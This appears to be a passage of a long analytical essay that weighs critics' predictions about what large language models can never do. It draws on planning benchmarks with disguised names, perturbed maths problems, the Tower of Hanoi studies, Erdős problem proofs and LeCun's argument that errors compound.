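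The other question is whether building bigger models is the way to better AI. Pinker doubted that bigger models would stop making blunders, but admitted that what these networks could do had already proved his intuitions wrong. He also said that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs, because it had no way to represent intentions. People now use its successors for both. So either later training gave the models a way to represent intentions, or these tasks don't require one.

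Aaronson asked Marcus for specific examples of tasks that GPT-3 did badly and that Marcus predicted "GPT-10" would also do badly if nobody added new ideas. This was a good request, because a premise that doesn't rule out any particular task can never be proved wrong by what models already do.

Marcus answered with a test he had given before. He would post a video admitting he was wrong if a GPT-10 that was just like GPT-3 but bigger could read whole novels, watch whole films, answer subtle questions about the characters and their motives, and say when to laugh.

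### Judging the answer in 2026

Current models can take in a whole novel, and some can take in a film. Even if one discussed both brilliantly, Marcus wouldn't owe anyone a video, because nobody has built the GPT-10 he described. Today's models differ from GPT-3 in their training, accepted inputs and surrounding software, as well as in size.

Whether that counts in Marcus's favour depends on which additions he had in mind. Reinforcement learning and chain of thought are the difficult cases, because he had said that GPT-10 must have no extra bells and whistles, and these look like extras. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy describes reinforcement learning on checkable problems as a major new stage of training that leads models to develop strategies that look like reasoning. If this is what Marcus meant by a new idea, he was right that developers would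 need one.

But in 2022 Marcus already knew about early forms of both reinforcement learning and chain-of-thought prompting, and wasn't impressed by either. He mentioned reinforcement learning as a way to keep the system in check, and said that models trained with it still had no real understanding. He also dismissed the discovery that GPT-3 did better when users added "Let's think step by step" to a question. Davis had used that phrase when asking GPT-3 when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again, and the model had worked out that it would take nine months. Marcus said models needed symbol manipulation. Artur d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, also presents the neurosymbolic approach as an alternative to chain-of-thought prompting and reinforcement learning, not as another name for them.

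These methods probably go beyond the pure scaling Marcus doubted without being the ingredient he said was missing. In his defence, in 2022 reinforcement learning for language models mostly used human ratings, and nobody had yet shown him a model trained to reason at length.

Marcus has a better case with the harness, the software around the model. In 2022 he said that using a language model as one component of a larger system, with a memory for symbolic propositions that it could read and write, would be a paradigm shift. Coding agents come fairly close to that. *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* argues that Anthropic's Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. In a May post, Marcus (2026) called the use of harnesses and neurosymbolic tools "absolute vindication". Such systems do rely heavily on ordinary programs, which shows that symbolic tools are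 useful but not that models can't reason without them. Corrêa and colleagues got their planning results from models with no tools, although programs that check answers may well have helped to train those models.

His premise about world models is harder to judge. It has not been refuted since 2020, but largely because he never tied it to a task that a model with today's additions would fail. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) still argues against the idea that scaling is all you need, and points to persistent problems with reliable symbolic reasoning. Someone could accept all of this and still expect language models to reach any capability with the right additions, and developers have readily added to their models.

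### Planning, one generation at a time

Kambhampati's group made a more testable argument than Marcus did. The group meant its benchmark, *PlanBench* (2022), to track progress, and kept retesting new models on it. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), an early study by the group, found that GPT-3, InstructGPT and the openly available BLOOM all did poorly on block-stacking problems, most of which needed eight moves or fewer. A preliminary human baseline for finding a shortest plan was 70%.

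The group's premise was that language models work by approximate retrieval, producing text that resembles what they have seen. If so, they should do much worse when the problems keep their logical structure but lose their familiar words. Mystery Blocksworld tests this by giving the actions and relations unrelated names. Valmeekam and colleagues reported these results from 600 problems in each version, with no worked example in the prompt:

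| Model | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, disguised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 213 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 356 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 |
| o1-mini | 340 | 115 |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 |

Until September 2024, the premise passed the backward test easily. Models had improved from poor to fair on the ordinary problems but stayed near zero on the disguised ones. A worked example helped a little, but no model without o1's training reached 5%. When the researchers told GPT-4 how to translate the disguised names back, it still solved only 10%. Then, that month, o1-preview solved more than half of the disguised problems. A premise can therefore fit all the past results and still be a poor basis for predicting the next ones.

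The results for the two o1 models also show that the disguised problems measure something different from the ordinary ones. o1-mini did slightly worse than Llama on the ordinary problems and far better on the disguised ones. In case the disguise had been in o1's training data, the researchers made another version with random strings for names. o1-preview solved 224 of those problems.

Valmeekam and colleagues amended their view, now describing earlier language models as approximate retrievers and o1 as an approximate reasoner. The amended claim could still be proved wrong, even though it no longer applies "LLMs can't plan" to the model that could. It implies that newer models without o1's kind of training should still fail when the words are unfamiliar.

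Corrêa and colleagues later produced results that test this. The scores on their 360 problems were:

| Model | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

GPT-4.1 came out a few months after DeepSeek-R1, but it doesn't write a long chain of thought before it answers, and it solved none of the renamed problems. The amended claim passed this test, but it covers only models that few people would now choose for planning.

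Valmeekam and colleagues also pointed out that o1's score fell sharply on problems with more than five blocks, and that it wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable problems in the random-string version impossible. These were fair criticisms of o1-preview but weaker reasons to expect a permanent limit. The newer test includes stacking problems with up to 477 blocks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of the 45 problems in that domain, five more than the best conventional planner. GPT-5 found a valid plan of 1,729 steps for a set of lifts, which counts against Yann LeCun's argument that small errors must accumulate until long answers go wrong.

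These successes are still open to dispute, because Gemini may have drawn on similar puzzles from its training. Its chain of thought shows that it often recognised a familiar puzzle behind the random strings, such as Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes around a grid. When Corrêa and colleagues checked this by domain, they found that Gemini regularly recognised four of the eight domains and never recognised the other four. Renaming reduced the number of problems it solved by seven in each group, so recognition can't explain most of its success.

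The most recent study is less favourable to the models. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed the relations in block-stacking problems a few at a time, which left every solution unchanged. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40% with everything renamed. The model never refused a problem, but it wrote more malformed or impossible actions as more names changed. The problems were small enough to solve by simple exhaustive search. Debnath and colleagues still call language models unreliable planners.

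This is good evidence that wording matters independently of difficulty, though how much it matters varies greatly between models. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer problems after renaming, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer. The 40% is the surprising number under the original premise, because the best score on disguised problems before o1 was below 5%.

A critic can also accept that the plans are valid but deny that the model reasoned its way to them. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes research in which a model reached correct solutions even though its written reasoning was invalid. That may well affect how much we can trust a model's explanations. But a critic who moves from "models can't find valid plans" to "models find valid plans without really reasoning" has given up the prediction about what models can do.

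Marcus reports in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that a neurosymbolic hybrid used nearly a hundred times less energy on planning problems. That supports at most a practical limit on language models, not a limit on what they can learn to do.

### The track record of both sides

People who argue about AI often cite their opponents' many failed predictions. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat a chess grandmaster would also be able to find chess boring and prefer writing poetry. Deep Blue, the program that beat a grandmaster, couldn't play draughts. Many people expected diminishing returns when OpenAI made GPT-3 more than ten times larger than any earlier network. Gwern recalls in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that most of them, himself included, were surprised when the benefits continued.

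Predictions of fast progress have failed too. Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and that deadline passed decades ago. Alexander himself suggested in 2020 that models with 100 trillion parameters would arrive in about two years, and they didn't.

A bet about image generators embarrassed both sides. In June 2022, DALL-E 2 often drew the right objects in the wrong combination. For example, it put lipstick on the astronaut when the prompt asked for a fox wearing lipstick. Alexander expected such problems to disappear after a few months of research. Vitor, one of his readers, thought truly solving them was "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building general AI. They bet $100 on five prompts. The best model available in June 2025 would get ten attempts at each, and Alexander would win if it drew at least three of the five scenes correctly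 in every detail.

Alexander declared victory in his bet after three months, but professional graders then gave him one scene out of five. In January 2024 they gave him two, although prediction market users had put the chance of a win by the end of 2023 at 62%. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reports that GPT-4o drew all five scenes in June 2025 and that the judge agreed he had won. This took about three years instead of "a few months". The task was supposed to need general AI, but it didn't, at least in the form they had agreed on.

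Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, accepted the result but not the conclusion. He wrote that the five prompts were public and might have been in the training data, and that success on them isn't mastery of combining parts into wholes. He asked GPT-4o for a stage with characters including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander had also found a prompt that the model couldn't get right. Marcus predicted that counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, because of limitations inherent in language models.

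Unlike most, that prediction has a date, but "easy to find" is too vague. Even if a model drew 95% of such scenes correctly, a determined critic could find failures in an afternoon. The prediction would be much more informative if it included a method for choosing the prompts and the share of them the model will get wrong.

Lists of failed predictions are also biased, because a model can refute a prediction of "never" at any time, but no amount of waiting can confirm one. Suppose critics made a hundred such predictions in 2020, forty of them true, and by 2026 models had refuted thirty of the sixty false ones. Someone who looks only at the settled predictions will find thirty, all wrong, even though 40% of the original hundred and 57% of the seventy still open are true.

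A list of disproved claims about what AI can never do can't include the claims that haven't been disproved yet, and some of those may be correct. Alexander overlooks this when he writes that every time people have named something AI can never do without real understanding, AI has gone on to do it.

A prediction of "soon" can fail if it gives a date, and people remember the spectacular failures, but a forecaster who says "within a few years" can keep extending the deadline. A prediction that misses its date can also come true later, as Alexander's did. The miss shows that the forecaster was too confident about the timing, which does little to support an argument for "never".

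A track record is more credible when someone with no stake in it scores it against criteria that both sides agreed on beforehand. Alexander claimed a win that outside graders rejected. In 2025, Marcus reviewed his own 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" and found that it hadn't anticipated how well Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, might work, but that it was "bang on" in most other respects.

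With those corrections, the record is still useful, mainly as evidence about methods of prediction. Collecting a model's silliest mistakes has been a poor way to find out what its successors can't do, so a new argument based on such mistakes deserves little confidence, whoever makes it. Optimists who assumed that a visible flaw would disappear within a few months have also predicted poorly.

The record is weaker evidence against an argument with a new premise. If someone derives a limit from the mathematics of the network, the fact that Marcus's trophy prompt stopped working years ago doesn't refute the derivation. The derivation has to be checked separately, against what models already do on the tasks it covers.

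## When the partial success is said not to be the capability

A critic can also argue that the partial successes don't show the capability, because models recalled the answers from their training data, exploited a shortcut in the test, or passed an exam that measures understanding in people but not in machines. If that's right, the critic doesn't have to explain how a barrier let models get partway to the capability, since they don't have it at all.

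This reply is sometimes correct. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to *AI and Math State of the Art*, GPT-5 had found ten existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the main online list of Erdős problems, called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation".

### Why a good score might mean little

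*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives a careful version of the argument. It starts with why exams work on people. Someone who can define a haiku can usually recognise and write one too, because people misunderstand concepts in only a few predictable ways. A person who thinks the lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will expose the mistake.

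Mancoridis and colleagues treat a way of understanding a concept as a function *f* that labels every relevant piece of text valid or invalid, with *f*\* as the correct function. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions that people answer correctly only if their *f* is *f*\*. But a keystone is guaranteed to rule out only the misunderstandings that people have. A model that misunderstood a concept in a way no person does could answer every keystone question correctly and still have the wrong *f*. They call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages.

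Models have plenty of opportunity to end up like this, because the text they are trained on includes exam questions and worked answers. They don't need to remember the answers word for word. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, suggest that models match a new question to reasoning steps they saw in training. In their view, this is more than memorising words but less than reasoning.

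Someone who says a model only recalls its training data can explain away almost any good score, so they should also say where the model will do badly. If models only recall, they should do worse on problems reworded without changing the logic and on problems written after their training data was collected. They should also fail to apply a familiar rule to problems larger than any in the published examples. A person with a real but partial skill also makes more mistakes on longer problems, so on this last test the pattern of errors matters more than the decline itself.

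### Changing the names and numbers

GSM8K is a set of more than 8,000 school maths word problems that developers long used to compare models. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 of them into templates and made 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. They also made versions with extra conditions, and versions with a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. They tested 25 models. These are the percentages that five of them got right:

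| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two conditions added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, with the irrelevant detail that five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. When asked how many kiwis Oliver has, o1-mini subtracted the five small ones.

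Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that current models can't do genuine logical reasoning. They reported that every model's performance dropped when they changed the names and numbers in maths problems, but the change made almost no difference to GPT-4o, and o1-mini did slightly better. If a drop shows that a model is recalling answers, these two models passed the test in 2024.

The drops in the smaller models are also less certain than they look. A model that finds one question hard will probably find most of its fifty versions hard too, so the versions aren't independent tests. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and allowed for this. Only eight showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers, and allowing for that removed the significance in half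 of those cases. With only 100 original questions, though, a drop can be real without being significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in an appendix that their results aren't significant under the assumptions of an earlier critique, though they prefer their own assumptions. Papers still cite the drops as a sign of memorisation, including *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026).

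The irrelevant clause caused much larger drops, which are the best evidence in the paper, and Długosz and colleagues didn't retest it. Some models did no better even when they were shown eight worked versions of the same question without the clause. However, school word problems rarely include an irrelevant number, and some pupils would probably subtract the small kiwis too. We would need pupils' scores on the same questions to know how much of this weakness is specific to models.

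In a newer study, *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) expanded the same 100 problems into 4,473 tests and gave them to four models, all from 2025 or earlier. The stronger models handled paraphrases, typing errors and odd formatting well. But all four broke down when the prompt included contradictory instructions and did badly on questions with an impossible premise, where they calculated an answer instead of objecting.

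A model that obeys a stray order to ignore the question may have trouble deciding which instructions to follow, even if it can do the sum. The results on questions with impossible premises fit the recall explanation better, because they suggest that the model calculates out of habit. Yet the same models reliably declined to answer when essential information was missing, and habit alone wouldn't produce that.

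Neither follow-up tested a model from 2026. Renaming the planning problems had little effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is from that year. Recall may well account for part of the older and smaller models' scores, but it has become a weaker explanation as models have improved.

There is less evidence about newer problems. In June 2025, Apple researchers noticed that models did worse on the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, than on the 2024 AIME, although people had done better in 2025. The researchers suggested that models may have seen the older questions in training. That is plausible, but a stronger test would use problems that nobody had solved.

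### Making the puzzle bigger

The AIME comparison comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which is better known for its puzzles. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, so adding disks makes the puzzle much longer without changing its rules. The paper also uses a checkers puzzle, a river-crossing puzzle and a block-stacking puzzle, which can be lengthened in the same way. Each model had 25 attempts at each size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and a program checked every move.

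Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size both kinds scored about zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in reasoning mode was nearly perfect with five disks (31 moves) and failed with eight (255 moves). A model also began to write less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size where it failed, even though it had tokens left.

Within days, Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he said was mostly written by the AI model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiment. His clearest point was that the river-crossing puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, so models had scored zero on puzzles that can't be solved. Shojaee and colleagues removed those sizes from a revised version of their paper, but replied that models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and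 the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves.

Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of space or stopped because the answer was getting too long, and he quoted one model's output that gave length as the reason for stopping. But by his estimate of about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 disks, and he acknowledged that most models failed before nine. Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255. Stopping early leaves the solution unfinished, so it doesn't explain a wrong move near the start.

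Slips must have become more frequent as the puzzle grew, because a constant slip rate would not add up to so many failures. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it gets *T* steps in a row right with probability *p*<sup>*T*</sup>. If "nearly perfect" at 31 moves means 95%, the same slip rate would still give 66% at 255 moves, but Claude's solutions were almost always wrong at that size. DeepSeek-R1 also still failed when Shojaee and colleagues removed the randomness from its choice of tokens.

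Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran too few trials for firm conclusions. He took this as proof that they understood the puzzle. But programs for the Tower of Hanoi are standard in textbooks, so a model that only recalls them would also pass this test.

The strongest evidence for the recall explanation is the comparison between puzzles. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only four in the river crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so models had seen few of them. Lawsen instead attributes the difference to the puzzles themselves, because every Hanoi move follows from a simple rule, whereas other puzzles require search. Choosing between these explanations would require counting how often each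 puzzle appears in the training data.

Another result doesn't fit so well. Models failed at about the same size of Tower of Hanoi puzzle even when the prompt included the full algorithm. If they had only lacked a remembered method, giving them one should have helped, so their difficulty was in carrying out many steps without a mistake. That is a weakness, but many people who understand the puzzle would also lose their place somewhere in 255 moves.

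Nor has the limit stayed where it was in every puzzle, as the later results on block stacking show.

### Defining a concept without being able to use it

Mancoridis and colleagues tested their theory on seven models and 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to recognise examples of the concept, write new ones and edit existing ones. GPT-4o, for example, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that they didn't rhyme.

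The failure rate, called the Potemkin rate, was 0.40 for both writing and editing examples and 0.55 for recognising them. Guessing gets half of the recognition questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate on those questions to make 1 mean pure guessing. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that models answered about 28% of them wrongly.

That is much worse than we would expect from a person who can define the concepts perfectly, so the study is good evidence that we can infer less from a correct definition when a model gives it than when a person does. But it is poor evidence that the models don't understand the concepts at all, because a model with no grasp of them would score 1 on recognition, and these models scored roughly halfway between that and a perfect score.

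The formal definition is also very strict, since *f* has to match *f*\* on every possible example. One mistake counts as a failure to understand the concept, so an English teacher who misjudges a single haiku would fail too. Some of the questions also required judgement. The psychology examples came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and experts decided which showed a given bias.

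In a second test, the researchers had models grade their own answers, with no human marking. The models disagreed with themselves about 31% of the time, a scaled rate of 0.62. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model that wrongly rejects a correct answer has also made a mistake. The result shows that the models are unreliable, but an unreliable model may still have part of the skill.

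The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, so its percentages may not apply to current ones, but its main warning still does. A test used as a proxy for a skill in people must be validated again before it is used that way for machines. One way to avoid the problem is to test the task itself. For example, a correct proof of a previously unproved theorem is an instance of proving new theorems, so no proxy is needed.

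### Problems with no solution to recall

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes the problem as simple to explain and mathematically deep. A later project translated the 18-page proof into 1.2 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

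In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten more results, from an early version of its model Astra. Quartz (2026) reported that each problem had been open for at least ten years and that the Lean proofs left no step unproved. OpenAI said that finding all ten solutions cost about $2,000 (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). People then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many problems it had tried without success.

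The research organisation Epoch AI set out to answer that sort of question with a benchmark of 68 problems, described in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). Bloom chose them from the 652 problems on his list that were still open in August 2026. Each seemed difficult and interesting, and worth a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved it. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, in a single attempt limited to $300 of computing and 72 hours. It has no internet access, but it can use mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers.

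Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that, in the first results, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems and the other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Epoch then gave Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets, which raised its total to five and brought the cost to more than $220,000. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, but only four of its ten attempts at the other three succeeded. All 172 of its attempts at the remaining problems failed.

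In October, OpenAI released more than 700 proofs from another unreleased model. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them by that release. (The list includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI.)

The evidence for these results varies in strength. Epoch itself ran the attempts that solved the first five, and checked the proofs with a program maintained by the organisation that develops Lean. The program accepts only proofs of the exact statement that Epoch set, but somebody still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original problem. Epoch took 50 of the 68 statements from a library that Google DeepMind maintains, and Bloom reviewed the ones that Epoch had formalised with AI.

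Epoch links to OpenAI's Lean proofs and papers for the October solutions but doesn't say who has checked them. Outsiders can run the Lean proofs through a checker. The manuscripts without Lean proofs need expert readers, and OpenAI has warned, according to The Next Web, that these could contain errors. OpenAI had the same problem in February, when an internal model attempted ten research-level problems. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

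So the strongest independent evidence covers a handful of problems rather than hundreds. A handful is enough to refute the claim that models can never prove anything new. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls earlier results of this kind an "existence proof" that AI can contribute to research mathematics.

### What recall can still explain

A critic can still suggest that a solution already existed and everyone had missed it, as with the ten papers in 2025. This is possible but less likely for problems that an expert picked for their difficulty and interest. Producing the earlier paper would confirm it.

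More plausibly, the models recalled methods from the huge amount of mathematics they had learned from, and Epoch's library gave them more to draw on. A proof nobody had written before might still combine known techniques in a fairly routine way. Mathematicians will have to read the proofs to judge how original they are, and Epoch was still waiting for their assessments in September.

But this claim is much weaker than the critic's original one. Mathematicians also learn techniques from papers and combine them to prove new theorems. If "recall" includes this, then recall is enough to produce publishable mathematics, and being limited to recall is no longer a reason to expect models to fail at it. A critic could add that no combination of known techniques will ever produce a whole new theory, which may be true but needs its own argument.

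The model also had help from a harness that let it run code, test partial proofs in Lean and try again after an error. This matters if the prediction was about a model working alone. But luck doesn't explain the result, because random guesses don't produce a long formal proof, let alone a proof of the same problem in six attempts out of six.

The 63 problems that Astra didn't solve in September show that its skill was limited, at least at that cost and with the extra work of writing everything in Lean. They can't show that the five successes were only apparent, because a system with no skill would have solved none. Erdős problems are also just one part of mathematics, and results on them may not carry over to other fields.

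Recall will become a better explanation of scores on this benchmark as the published solutions enter the training data of later models. Epoch plans to leave out any problem that someone solved before a model's training data ends. Each result therefore has to be checked separately for recall, since the same model can recall the answer to one problem and work out the answer to another.

### Saying in advance what would count

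Anyone who says that a success isn't the real capability should specify what would count as the real capability before the next result comes out. Otherwise they can always choose a definition that excludes whatever models have just done.

Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to achieve a "novel" goal, and they stress novelty because it separates reasoning from memorised solutions. An unsolved problem is about as novel as a goal can be. By this definition, Astra did some reasoning in September 2026, and anyone who rejects the definition should propose another.

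Shojaee and colleagues instead want models to carry out long sequences of steps without tools, because they think using a tool doesn't show understanding. This standard is clear, and anyone can test it. But an ordinary program can write out every move for a 12-disk Tower of Hanoi, and nobody thinks that program could do research. If the dispute is about research, whether a model can write out the moves doesn't settle it.

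They also appeal to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rulebook, and argued that the man understands nothing. Even if that is true, the man's answers are all correct. If language models are like him, they could prove any theorem without understanding it, so the argument can't support a prediction that they will fail to prove one.

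A critic who does expect models to fail could name the tasks. For example, 51 of Bloom's 68 problems were still unsolved on 29 October. The critic could predict how many of those problems models will solve by the end of 2027, with which tools and at what cost, and say how many would change their mind. Someone who thinks models will never do such work can add a date without claiming anything more, since "never" already includes 2027.

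## From occasional to reliable success

In Epoch AI's tests, Astra solved two Erdős problems on every attempt, but succeeded on four of its ten attempts at three others. A critic can accept these results and still predict that models will never be dependable, because they sometimes make mistakes and long tasks give them many chances to do so. This prediction avoids the crudest form of the already-achieved problem, since the critic expects occasional success. But the critic still needs to identify a barrier that lets a model succeed four times in ten and stops it from ever reaching 99 in a hundred.

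### LeCun's argument from accumulating errors

Yann LeCun proposed such a barrier in a debate at New York University in March 2023. He assumed that each token has a probability *e* of making the answer wrong, whatever came before, so an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *e* is 0.001, a 10,000-token answer is correct about once in 22,000 attempts. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)" on his slide.

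The algebra is correct, as Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, but the formula gives a low number only because *e* is 0.001. If *e* were one in a million, the same 10,000 steps would succeed 99% of the time. In posts reproduced on a Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun accepted that training can make *e* smaller but said that it can't eliminate the problem entirely. He is right, and training can't eliminate human accountants' errors either, but a task of finite length doesn't require an error rate of zero.

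According to one early version of the argument, which *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* sets out before rejecting, halving the error rate only doubles the length of text a model can write coherently. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same mathematics. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it has a 50% chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps without an error. Raising *p* from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny gain on a test of single steps, but it increases that number of steps from 69 to 693.

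So to predict permanent failure at a given length, LeCun needs a floor that *e* can't fall below, and the formula doesn't provide one.

### Where the formula's assumptions fail

The formula also assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from an error. LeCun wrote the independence assumption on his slide, and Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun later called it a strong assumption.

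Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate is constant. They gave models a list of common words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The models didn't have to plan or recall facts, and nearly all got the first turn right. But within 15 turns, even the best of these models, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs. The error rate also rose as the runs went on.

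To find out why, the researchers edited the record of the model's earlier answers. The more wrong answers they inserted, the worse the model did at turn 100. Larger models had the same weakness. LeCun's formula overestimated these models' chance of success, because one mistake made the next more likely. But the accuracy of Qwen3's reasoning versions at turn 100 hardly changed, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

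In a harder version, the models had to add up many numbers in a single turn. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it was about one in 10,000, and the probability of GPT-5 getting through 10,000 steps without an error would be about 0.36, far higher than 0.00005. However, these steps were very easy, and a sum can be split into parts, so the models may do much worse on real work.

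Errors aren't independent either, though people disagree about whether this makes a fully correct output more or less likely. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), a paper on industrial uses of LLMs, suggests that a fully correct output can be less likely than the formula implies when one wrong assumption spoils everything after it. But if *e* is the average error rate, clustered errors make a fully correct output more likely. For example, if 100 documents of ten items each contain ten wrong items in total, 90 documents are perfect when the errors are in ten different documents, and 99 are perfect when the errors are all in one.

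*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues against LeCun that most errors happen at a few key tokens, where the model makes a real choice. It replaces his formula with (1 − *e*<sub>key</sub>)<sup>*k*</sup>(1 − *e*<sub>non</sub>)<sup>*n* − *k*</sup>, where *k* is the number of key tokens, and *e*<sub>key</sub> and *e*<sub>non</sub> are the error rates at key and other tokens. This slows the predicted decline in success, since 10,000 tokens might include only 100 real choices. But if twice as much work involves twice as many choices, the decline is still exponential.

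The assumption that models can't recover from mistakes matters most. LeCun defined *e* as the chance that a token leaves the tree of correct answers. A reasoning model that writes a false step, notices it and goes back hasn't left that tree, so *e* should count only the mistakes that the model never repairs. If a model makes a mistake once in 1,000 steps but repairs 99% of them, it completes 10,000 steps with no unrepaired mistakes about 90% of the time.

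The early version of the argument included an answer to this reply. According to that answer, models could learn to fix their mistakes only from an enormous collection of mistakes with human corrections, which was unlikely ever to exist. Reinforcement learning removed the need for such a collection, because the model makes its own mistakes during training and can learn which fixes work.

### A million steps without a mistake

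A system can also correct errors that the model doesn't notice. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Shojaee and colleagues had found that a much stronger model failed on a version that takes 255.

Meyerson and colleagues made a separate call to the model for every move, and showed it only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. Their software repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded very long or badly formatted answers because these were wrong more often, and every move it selected was correct.

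If the right answer has probability *p* and competes with a single wrong one, it gets *k* votes ahead first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>).

If the model errs on one step in 1,000 and an answer needs a three-vote lead to win, the wrong answer wins on about one step in a billion, so a million-move solution succeeds about 99.9% of the time. Without voting, the chance would be practically zero. The lead needed grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a far longer puzzle needs only a slightly larger lead.

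This method works only if errors differ from one sample to the next and the right answer is more common than any wrong one at every step. Meyerson and colleagues vote on single moves to meet the second condition, because two long answers rarely match exactly. Sinha and colleagues voted on whole answers and got only marginal gains.

The researchers also supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, which people can't usually do for research. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes a more typical long task, debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. The Hanoi result refutes the general principle that a small error rate must ruin a long task, but it doesn't show that voting would work for tasks like METR's.

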